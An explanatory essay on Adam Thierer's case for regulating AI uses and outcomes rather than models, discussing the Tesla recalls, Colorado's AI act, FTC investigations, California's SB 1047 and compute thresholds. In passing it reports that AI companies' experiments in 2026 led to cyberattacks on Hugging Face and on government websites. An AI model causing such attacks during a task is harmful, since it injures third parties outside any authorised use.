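# Adam Thierer's case for regulating AI uses and outcomes instead of models

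## Thierer's principle and the ideas behind it

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst in Washington, argues that government should act on the harm people do with artificial intelligence, mostly through existing law, and should leave the building of AI systems largely alone. In June 2023 he wrote in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a filing to the US telecommunications agency NTIA, that AI governance "should focus on system outcomes instead of system inputs or design". The dispute is still going on. In October 2026 MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, called for almost the opposite of Thierer's rule. In December Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argued that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of the most advanced models.

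Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a nonprofit research organisation that describes itself as nonpartisan. He previously worked at the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, all sympathetic to free markets. His running list of AI writings goes back at least to a 2014 essay on the problems with a federal robotics commission.

In spring 2023 Washington was considering much stronger measures than Thierer wanted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee on May 16 that the country needed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed the call a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. Fox News reported that prominent technology leaders wanted to halt AI development until people understood its dangers better. Thierer opposed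 both ideas. He co-wrote "Stop the AI Pause" in April, and in June he and Neil Chilson criticised proposals for licences and for an "FDA for algorithms" in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing*. Such an agency, named after the Food and Drug Administration, would approve AI products before anyone could sell them. NTIA took a milder approach in its own inquiry, asking about audits of AI systems and about impact assessments, in which a company works out a system's likely harms and writes them down.

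### One model, many uses

In this debate, a model is a trained AI system before anyone has put it to a particular purpose. A hospital might use a language model to translate discharge instructions, an employer might use the same model to rank job applicants, and a swindler might use it to write emails in the name of a bank. These are three uses, or applications, of one model. Outcomes are the results of each use, such as a patient reading the right or wrong dose, the employer passing over qualified women, or a pensioner losing her savings.

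Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in operations, so a legislature can set a threshold as a number of operations before anyone knows what a model above it will be useful for.

A rule on an AI model binds its developer in the same way whether the customer is a hospital, an employer or a swindler. Rules on uses hold the employer to discrimination law, the swindler to fraud law and the hospital to the ordinary rules of patient care. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly treats model developers, application deployers and end users as separate stages at which policy can intervene. Thierer wants the law to focus mostly on deployers and end users.

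### Who has to prove what

Thierer's preference for regulating outcomes rests on an older argument about the burden of proof. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) argued that policymakers must choose between two defaults. Under permissionless innovation, people may develop and release new technology without prior approval, and the law responds when problems appear. Under the precautionary principle, government restricts a technology until its makers show that it is safe. Thierer compares the first to presuming a defendant innocent until proven guilty. The second reverses that presumption, and he notes that people generally reject such a standard as unfair when the accused is an individual.

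Thierer would put the burden of proof on a technology's critics, much as a criminal trial puts it on the prosecutor. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) wrote that critics have to prove a risk, not just hypothesise it, with an analysis that weighs benefits as well as costs. Good enough evidence could therefore, in principle, overcome the presumption in favour of a technology before any harm occurs.

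The analogy is loose because a criminal court judges something that has already happened, whereas a regulator looking at an unreleased product can only forecast its effects. When a presumption in favour of a product is mistaken, the loss may fall on customers or bystanders who had no say in the release. Thierer replies that the opposite mistake also has victims, but that it is harder to see the people who would have benefited from a device that never reached the market.

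Thierer also argues that engineers learn how a system fails by running it, so a rule that forbids trials also keeps them from discovering those failures. Precautionary rules can therefore restrict products over dangers that never materialise and miss failures that nobody foresaw. The second problem is more interesting because it applies even if a regulator does not mind slowing innovation.

In the 2022 essay, Thierer describes the precautionary principle strictly, as holding back an innovation until its creators can prove that it will not cause "any theoretical harms". The Wingspread Statement of 1998, the classic text he goes on to quote, is weaker. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science has not fully established cause and effect, but it does not require proof of harmlessness. Someone could accept the Wingspread wording and ask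 only for testing before release. In *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir criticize permissionless innovation, which they describe as a doctrine that presents government regulation as the enemy of innovation. They point to the social and democratic harms that have come with lightly regulated AI.

The March 2023 study draws its evidence from the history of American communications. For most of the twentieth century, telephone and broadcasting firms worked under licences, price controls and limits on the businesses they could enter, and the study blames that regime for high prices and a shortage of competitors. Computing was free of these rules, and Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no permit to launch a new computer or program. When the internet opened to commerce in the 1990s, the Clinton administration chose to let the private sector lead, and by 2021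 the digital economy accounted for 10.3 percent of US gross domestic product.

The contrast is striking, but one country's experience with two sets of industries cannot show how much of the growth came from the legal default. The study also calls Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online intermediaries from liability for what other people post, the "lynchpin" of the growth of online platforms. This complicates the comparison, because besides being free from prior approval, these companies were exempt from some of the lawsuits that are supposed to catch problems afterwards in Thierer's scheme for AI.

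### From mechanisms to outcomes

Nine days after the NTIA filing, Thierer set out his reasoning in an essay on R Street's site, *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*. It starts from a warning by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and at the time the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, against rules that stifle innovation "by focusing on mechanisms instead of on outcomes". In the sentence as The Ripon Forum printed it, Obernolte was complaining about European data privacy regulations. Thierer applies it to AI mandates, and takes "mechanisms" to mean the data sets, models and computational systems that go into a product.

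The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, advises policymakers to "regulate performance, not process." Castro (2023), in *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, explains this with credit scoring. A process rule would make lenders train their scoring models on diverse data. A performance rule would make them validate that the models assess risk accurately for every legally protected group, but let them choose how to achieve that. The lender can look for the cheapest method, and the regulator gets the result it wanted, whereas lenders might follow a process rule without achieving that result. Castro's next principle is to regulate sectors, not technologies. Safety officials already treat a surgeon's scalpel, a cook's knife and an industrial blade differently, and he thinks rules for AI should likewise depend on where it is used.

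Thierer then addresses the main reason people give for regulating mechanisms, which is to make AI explainable. A bank that refuses a loan should be able to say why, but it may not be able to if its software is a neural network with billions of internal values. In his filing, Thierer cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's remark that a list of a billion operations explains nothing to a human being, and adds that even the people who train such networks usually cannot explain particular decisions. If the law required an explanation before launch, he argues, developers would face a test with no clear passing mark, and each stage of inspection would give an official or an organised opponent a chance to delay the product. His essay calls these chances "endless innovation veto points." The filing also mentions other harms, including the exposure of trade secrets and users' private data.

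The March study compares compulsory AI audits to the reviews required by the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, under which federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of major projects. The first assessments were a few pages long. They now average more than 600 pages, with appendices of over 1,000, and take four and a half years to complete. Thierer expects AI audits to grow in the same way, as opponents learn to use them to cause delays.

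The explainability argument is convincing against a demand for complete explanations. It is less convincing against smaller demands, such as a duty to keep records of a model's training data or to tell a rejected borrower the main factors in the decision. Against these, the argument depends entirely on the claim that small duties grow, and the environmental statute is one example of this.

A second difficulty is that outcome rules need measurements, just as audits do. The filing warns that audits will run into measurement problems because the values at stake are hard to track and people define them differently. But before anyone can say that a hiring system produced a discriminatory result, someone has to decide what counts as discrimination and how large a gap between groups is too large. Existing statutes and court decisions supply some of those answers, which is one reason Thierer relies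 on them. Where they do not, shifting attention from process to outcome does not solve the measurement problem.

### What a rule targets and when it acts

Castro's lender could run the validation before making any loans. A rule requiring this would concern performance in a particular use, but the lender would have to comply before any borrower came to harm. "Outcomes, not mechanisms" therefore doesn't settle when a rule should apply. Lawyers call a duty like this, which a company must meet before it builds or releases a product, *ex ante*, or before the fact. *Ex post*, or after-the-fact, remedies such as lawsuits, fines and recalls follow a harm or a violation. Rules can target either outcomes or mechanisms, and can apply either *ex ante* or *ex post*, which gives four kinds of rule.

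| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule on the model** | A developer needs a licence to release a powerful model | An injured person sues the developer over a defect in the model's design |
| **Rule on the use** | An employer must file an impact assessment before screening applicants with AI | Rejected applicants sue the employer for discrimination |

Thierer's position is in the bottom right. He reaches it in two separate steps. The first, from the June 2023 essay, is to look at performance in context. The second, from permissionless innovation, is to wait for evidence of harm.

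Thierer most opposes the top left, and on both grounds. Altman's licensing agency belongs there. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds working templates for such a regime in aircraft certification, staged drug approval and nuclear plant safety requirements. Thierer still opposed the approach in September 2026, when he and Nicholas Thielman published *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) through R Street. It attacks a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and create a federal department to control the technology.

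Thierer opposes some rules even though they target uses of AI instead of models. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in Congress, would have required large companies to carry out impact assessments when they automate critical decisions about consumers, and to file them with the Federal Trade Commission. The requirement depended on the decision and its effect on a person's life, not on the model's size or capability. Thierer opposed the bill because it applied to every covered company whether or not anyone had shown harm. In his filing to NTIA, he asks government to encourage audits and assessments without requiring them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, summarise the resulting role for government as enforcing existing law and helping industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards and codes of practice that no court enforces.

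In R Street's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicted more state laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, and called the growing collection "fear-based red tape". These are mostly rules about uses, but part of his complaint is that states write them, so companies that sell nationwide would have to follow many different versions. Congress could override the states through preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law on the same subject.

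The top-right cell gets little attention in these early writings. Thierer's essay lists design-defect law among the remedies that can address AI risks, so he does not rule out suing a developer. But he does not welcome every after-the-fact remedy, since the March study counts "ex-post liability threats" among the burdens that badly drafted rules would place on innovators. The cell has since become more important. MacCarthy and Beier describe how AI companies' own experiments led to cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 on the firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models, so there was no employer or hospital to hold responsible and no commercial use to regulate. A court could still hold the developer liable afterwards. MacCarthy and Beier want legal safeguards on the experiments themselves.

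Thierer makes exceptions to his own default. His list of ways in which government already regulates outcomes includes the FDA's review and approval of medical devices that contain AI, and approval before sale is one of the clearest before-the-fact rules in American law. In the 2022 essay, he also accepts strict precaution where the potential harm is, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. His examples are both uses of AI. He says that autonomous weapons already meet the test and that some police uses of algorithmic profiling may.

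## How existing law would deal with harmful uses

Waiting for evidence of harm makes sense only if somebody can act on it. In his June 2023 essay for R Street, Thierer listed federal agencies that he thinks can. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can recall household goods, and in 2021 it reported on the powers it could use against AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the economy, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces laws against job discrimination. Thierer adds that it would be silly to call computers lawless just because the country never had a Federal Computer Commission.

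Where no agency steps in, an injured person can sue under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. Suppose a hospital's AI translator gets a dose wrong in the discharge instructions and a patient falls ill. To win a negligence claim, she would have to show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because nobody checked the translation, and that this failure made her ill. She could also sue the software's supplier for defective design, which in many states means showing that a safer design was feasible, or for failure to warn, if the supplier knew that the program made mistakes with numbers and didn't disclose it. She could bring these claims even if no legislator had anticipated such an error. Thierer (2024), in *White House Overreach on AI*, considers it a strength of the courts that they can address risks nobody could have foreseen.

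Thierer accepts that existing law may have gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth* (2024), he asked Congress to make all 439 federal departments review their own rules to find old ones that burden AI needlessly and gaps that need "targeted remedies". In the same testimony, he asked for a moratorium on new AI agencies, licensing systems and liability schemes. Congress would therefore stop most new remedies before it knew where the gaps were, though Thierer regards the pause as time to find them.

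### The Tesla recall

One of Thierer's examples is NHTSA's recall of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software in February 2023. Despite its name, the software only assists the driver, who has to watch the road and stay ready to take over while it steers, brakes and accelerates.

NHTSA found the problem in its own tests while investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software. The agency said the feature created "an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" because it did not follow traffic laws well enough (Michigan Public, 2023). On January 25 NHTSA told Tesla that cars could drive through certain intersections on a yellow light that was about to change, pause too briefly at some stop signs, misjudge their speed where the limit varied, and go straight from lanes marked for turning. The agency asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed to one on February 7, "while not concurring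 with the agency's analysis" (Tesla, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, 2023). The recall covered 362,758 vehicles, which Tesla would fix with a free software update that required no garage visit.

Thierer wrote that NHTSA used its authority to "mandate" this recall. Tesla called it voluntary, but the agency can order a recall if a carmaker refuses its request. Tesla had found only 18 warranty claims that might be related, and knew of no injuries or deaths. NHTSA acted on a risk that its testers had measured in a product already on the road. The case supports Thierer against critics who assume that regulators cannot act under existing law until someone is hurt, but it does not fit a strict rule of waiting for harm.

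In October 2025, after the update, the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas, described in NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It had reports of 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most concerned cars that ran red lights or entered lanes of oncoming traffic, but some drivers again described cars going straight on from turn-only lanes, one of the four faults in the 2023 recall. By December the number of complaints had risen from 44 to 62, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until mid-April to answer some of its questions because of the volume of data involved. These reports do not prove that the 2023 remedy failed, since Tesla had changed the software many times by then and roughly eight times as many cars had it. However, a recall fixes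 a particular version of the software, so it may not prevent faults in the new versions Tesla keeps releasing.

A larger recall, of Tesla's simpler Autopilot system, better shows what a software remedy can do. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from traffic. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person straight ahead, and 14 people died. Investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these 211 crashes, and in more than half of those it was five seconds or longer. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars to make the software better at keeping drivers' attention.

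NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99 percent of those cars had the update by the end of 2025. Few recalls of physical parts could reach that rate. But NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) shows that by April 2024 the agency had opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, after 20 crashes in the months following the recall. Tesla had told the agency that owners had to switch on part of the remedy and could easily switch it off again.

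The courts moved more slowly. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot struck a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025, more than six years later, a federal jury held the company one-third responsible, for defective design and failure to warn, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that the maker of an AI system can be held liable under ordinary product law even when a distracted human was driving.

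Cars are also unusually easy to monitor. A crash has a time, a place and often a police report, and since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance systems. Those reports prompted the agency to investigate Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records that the agency moved the investigation to a more serious stage in March 2026 after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Even so, the agency suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had hidden other crashes. Its Autopilot review had found that Tesla's cars mostly report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in just 18 percent of police-reported crashes. Enforcement after the fact therefore depended on a reporting duty that regulators had imposed beforehand, and the data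 were still incomplete.

### Permission before sale

The FDA, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the maker of a medical device before the device is sold. Federal law defines a medical device by its intended use, so a company that sells software to find strokes on brain scans comes under the agency, while the maker of a general chatbot normally does not. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. For the riskiest devices, the maker has to supply evidence that the product is safe and effective. The FDA can also order recalls after a device is on the market.

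Since medicine is an exception to Thierer's own default, the FDA is poor evidence that after-the-fact remedies are enough.

American car law falls somewhere between the two approaches. Federal safety standards apply before a car goes on sale, but manufacturers certify their own compliance. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into the data behind Tesla's certificate, including how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to such a car. A medical device maker would have had to argue that question with the FDA before any patient used the device.

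### Colorado and the rejected applicant

Colorado's 2024 AI law is the hard case for Thierer because it was written to regulate uses. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers, the businesses using the systems, had a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Employers would also have had to run risk management programmes, assess each system's impact, review it every year and make disclosures (Proskauer, *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*).

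Thierer (2025), in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, objected that laws like Colorado's demand "preemptive paperwork" on the mistaken assumption that AI systems are inherently biased. He thought that terms such as "substantial factor", "reasonable care" and "high-risk" were too open-ended, that states defined them inconsistently, and that small companies would suffer most while waiting for officials to interpret the terms. In his view, existing law would still cover any discrimination that occurred. The American Enterprise Institute's *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), which includes the joke that Colorado's definition of AI might cover a light switch, goes further and opposes any law specific to AI. It proposes barring discrimination whatever tool an employer uses.

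Thierer's complaint about small companies is stronger than his complaint about vagueness. The vagueness complaint also applies to negligence law, which he recommends, because "reasonable care" is its central term too. Judges have had much longer to work out what the term means in negligence law, and a negligence claim requires an injury. But in a new field, judges would still have to decide, one lawsuit at a time, how carefully an employer must check its software.

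The Future of Privacy Forum, a research and advocacy group, described the act as the "first comprehensive and risk-based approach" to AI accountability, according to the University of Denver. The best argument for the act's duties is that a person harmed by a biased system may never find out. Suppose software passes 300 of 1,000 men to the interview stage, but only 210 of 1,000 equally qualified women. It rejects 790 women, when without the bias it would have rejected 700. About one in nine of the rejected women lost an interview because of the bias, but none of them can tell whether she is one of those 90. She sees only a rejection email, while the employer or its supplier has the figures that would reveal the pattern. An impact assessment would make the employer examine those figures.

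A determined applicant can sometimes obtain such figures through a lawsuit. Derek Mobley sued Workday under existing discrimination law, saying that employers using its screening software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let his age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty, but did not decide whether the software discriminated. The case supports Thierer's view that existing laws can apply to new tools and even to their suppliers, but it depended on a plaintiff with an unusually large number of rejections.

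Most people would need an agency to investigate for them. In 2023 Thierer pointed to an EEOC memo on how employment law applies to algorithms, and to a joint statement on algorithmic discrimination by the heads of the EEOC, the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website in January 2025. In an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. These cases challenge practices that look neutral but shut out one group more than another without a good business reason, which is how bias in screening software usually appears. The joint statement had created no new duties, and the statutes behind it remain. Private plaintiffs can still use them, but the agencies have largely withdrawn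 from the kind of case the 2023 memo covered.

Thierer had mixed feelings about such enforcement. In 2024 he criticised President Biden's executive order on AI for its "open-ended language" on algorithmic discrimination and for pushing the FTC to police AI more aggressively without authority from Congress. He can consistently support the powers Congress has granted while opposing their expansion. Still, the statutes listed are a weaker remedy than they appear when they depend on an agency's willingness to enforce them.

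Colorado never enforced its 2024 AI act. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings, the legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, and Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. In *Colorado's AI Law Is a Cautionary Tale for the Nation*, Thierer presented the state's attempts to repair the original act as a warning against rushing. The new act drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk programmes. Businesses must keep records, offer human review, and tell people within 30 days of an adverse decision what part the software played, as CFO Dive reports. The new act also limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, marketed or contracted for, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

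PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from regulating the technology towards regulating its real-world outcomes. That is only partly right, because the law's requirements for notices and records are procedural. The rejected woman will now learn that software helped to reject her, which gives her a reason to call a lawyer. She won't be told its pass rates, which were 30 percent for men and 21 percent for women, and Colorado no longer requires the employer to check for that gap.

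On November 20, 2026, Colorado's new act was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had noted in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October. Its attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months to comply. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, wanted stronger rules.

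### Consumer law and the model developers

The agencies in these examples deal mostly with finished products and the businesses that use them. But in 2026 the FTC was investigating companies that build frontier models for possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

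The FTC needed no new AI statute to act against deceptive or unfair uses of AI. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A developer that advertised safeguards it did not run would be an easy case of deception. The cyberattack on Hugging Face that came out of AI companies' own experiments in the summer of 2026 is a harder case, because the victim was not a customer whom anyone had misled.

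Existing consumer law can therefore at least give investigators access to a model developer's files. A subpoena doesn't establish a violation, so whether the law can do more depends on what investigators find. Meanwhile, the companies have little guidance for planning because the FTC issued no rule in advance specifying which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. If the designs do change, the FTC will have influenced them through an investigation, and perhaps a settlement, under a statute even more open-ended than the Colorado law that Thierer faulted for its vague terms.

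## Why Thierer opposes rules on models and computing power

A consumer protection agency can investigate what a developer told the public, but it does not decide how powerful the developer's models may be. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the laboratories refused. That June, Thierer (2023) replied in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that such a pause ultimately means regulating computing power, and that governments would either fail at this or cause harm by trying. Some of his arguments are much stronger against a worldwide ban than against a modest safety law.

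### Uranium, surveillance and rival states

Thierer quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who contrasts computing power with uranium. The materials for a nuclear bomb are scarce, hard to work with and useful for little else, while data and computing power are easy to obtain and have many harmless uses. Thierer adds that the core of an AI system is code, which has no physical form, and that people can do AI research at home on ordinary hardware. Governments lose track of even uranium. In early 2023, international inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons had gone missing in Libya.

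This argument holds for a finished model, which anyone who has the file can copy, but it is much weaker for training a frontier model. A good home computer performing 10^14 operations a second would need more than 30,000 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the figure California lawmakers later chose. A cluster of 100,000 leading AI chips of 2024, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second, could in theory finish in twelve days, but it would fill a very large building and be hard to hide. Thierer accepts narrow export controls on AI hardware, though he expects buyers to find other sellers.

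Thierer also objects that the same technology can have both good and bad uses, which would be a problem even if inspectors could count every chip. Software that translates between languages can also produce disinformation, and a robotic exoskeleton can help a soldier fight or a paralysed person walk. A ban on the underlying technology takes away the good uses with the bad. Requiring safeguards restricts the good uses much less, provided that developers can block dangerous requests without blocking ordinary ones. Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, and Thierer recounts how the 1968 non-proliferation treaty was meant to promote them while limiting weapons.

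Thierer worries more about enforcement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had suggested several ways to control dangerous technologies, including surveillance that would let governments interrupt attempts at mass destruction. Thierer answers that this surveillance would have to reach every country where risky research might happen, and that officials would have to watch scientists continuously because the same work can lead to both helpful and harmful machines. He doubts that national leaders would agree to this, and quotes an analyst's warning that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk".

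That is a powerful objection to any scheme that must catch every researcher in the world. A government that only wants to know who is training the largest models would need far less surveillance. It could require the owners of big computing clusters to identify their biggest customers, much as banks do. Thierer lists "know-your-customer" guidelines among the existing tools that deserve a greater chance. Whether monitoring could stay this limited depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs.

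Thierer also expects rival states to ignore any limit. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and soon began a huge secret programme to make them. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. In the month the pause letter came out, the British government was promoting plans to spend £900 million on AI computing, including a new supercomputer.

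His own figures include a partial success, however. The number of nuclear weapons in the world fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000 by 2023. Thierer replies that nobody can tell how much of the decline came from agreements and how much from the expense of the weapons, and that material costs would not hold back software in the same way. But frontier models, at least, are expensive. A country also doesn't need its rivals' consent to regulate its own companies. A domestic safety rule may make the country somewhat less competitive, which is a good reason to keep compliance costs low, but the rule can still reduce the danger from models built at home.

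### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed a domestic rule of this sort, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a computing cost of more than $100 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). AEI's *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that much compute and Google's Gemini Ultra at half. The bill would therefore not have covered existing models, but it probably would have covered the next generation.

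Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes what the final version of the bill required of developers. A developer had to protect its model against theft and misuse, keep the ability to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a redacted safety plan. Before using or releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. The bill held developers to a standard of reasonable care, and the attorney general could seek civil penalties only in limited circumstances, including after actual harm.

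R Street and seven other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047. Their main complaint was that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). They argued that developers cannot fully control what their customers do, and that the harms in question were "entirely theoretical". *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, by Thierer's colleague Steven Greenhut, quotes Thierer's own objection that regulation "should not bottle up underlying system capabilities" and should address outputs and real-world performance. Thierer warned other lawmakers against "a sweeping war on computation" in R Street Institute's *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*.

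The bill would have required reasonable care, not complete control over customers. The negligence law that Thierer favours uses the same standard, but the bill would have applied it before anyone was hurt. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that it left developers to choose their own safety measures. According to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*, other supporters thought the public would lack protection if society could hold only the malicious user responsible for a grave harm.

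The harms were theoretical in the sense that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties. But Anthropic, which gave the bill measured support, expected serious misuse to become possible within perhaps one to three years. Less than two years later, in April 2026, it announced its Mythos model, whose cyber capabilities Charlie Bullock calls unprecedented in Lawfare. The absence of past disasters was therefore poor evidence about what the next models could do.

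Some objections led to amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that an early draft exempted developers who could show that a model was safe, but required this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee removed the exemption. Developers of open models, which anyone may download and modify, feared that they would have to build in a remote off switch, so the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford still thought the duty would discourage people from building on open models.

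An early draft also created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball imagines the Division operating when parents are using AI to teach their children at home and public schools are closing. The teachers' unions are alarmed, and the Division regulates the models replacing their members. Officials with power over a model could face pressure over every use of it, including uses unrelated to bioweapons. This is a better argument for Thierer's approach than the comparison with uranium, because it applies even to a regulator that knows exactly who is training which models. The final bill dropped the Division and gave enforcement to the attorney general, which reduced the danger.

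In *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, the R Street Institute also argued that the bill would hurt competition. As computing became cheaper, smaller companies would cross the threshold, and fear of liability would drive them to license closed models from the largest firms. Thierer makes a similar argument about state AI proposals in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, where he counts over 1,000 pending measures and predicts that so many proposals will hurt competition and the formation of new businesses.

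Fixed costs weigh more on small firms. A $2 million compliance programme adds 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but only 0.2 percent to a $1 billion run. But under the final version of SB 1047, a startup that spent less than $100 million on training a model, or less than $10 million on adapting a covered one, would have had no obligations. Falling prices would have taken models out of the bill's scope by bringing training costs below $100 million. The largest firms did not welcome the bill as protection from competitors, either. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Elon Musk joined Anthropic in cautious support. The worry about small firms applies better to the 1,000 state measures Thierer points to than to SB 1047.

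Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. That is close to Thierer's view. Newsom also wrote, in a passage that appears in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*, that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". Unlike the first objection, this one could support a rule that covers more models.

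A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers (over $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, but it does not set standards for them to meet, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They don't have to be able to shut a model down. SB 53 still regulates models before any harm occurs, and it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

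### What a compute threshold misses

That threshold is already out of date. In December 2026 Anthropic wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. It added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders could not have reliably told which models exceeded the threshold.

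Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. If lawmakers set a threshold at 10^26 because of what models at that level can do, models far below the threshold will be able to do the same within a year.

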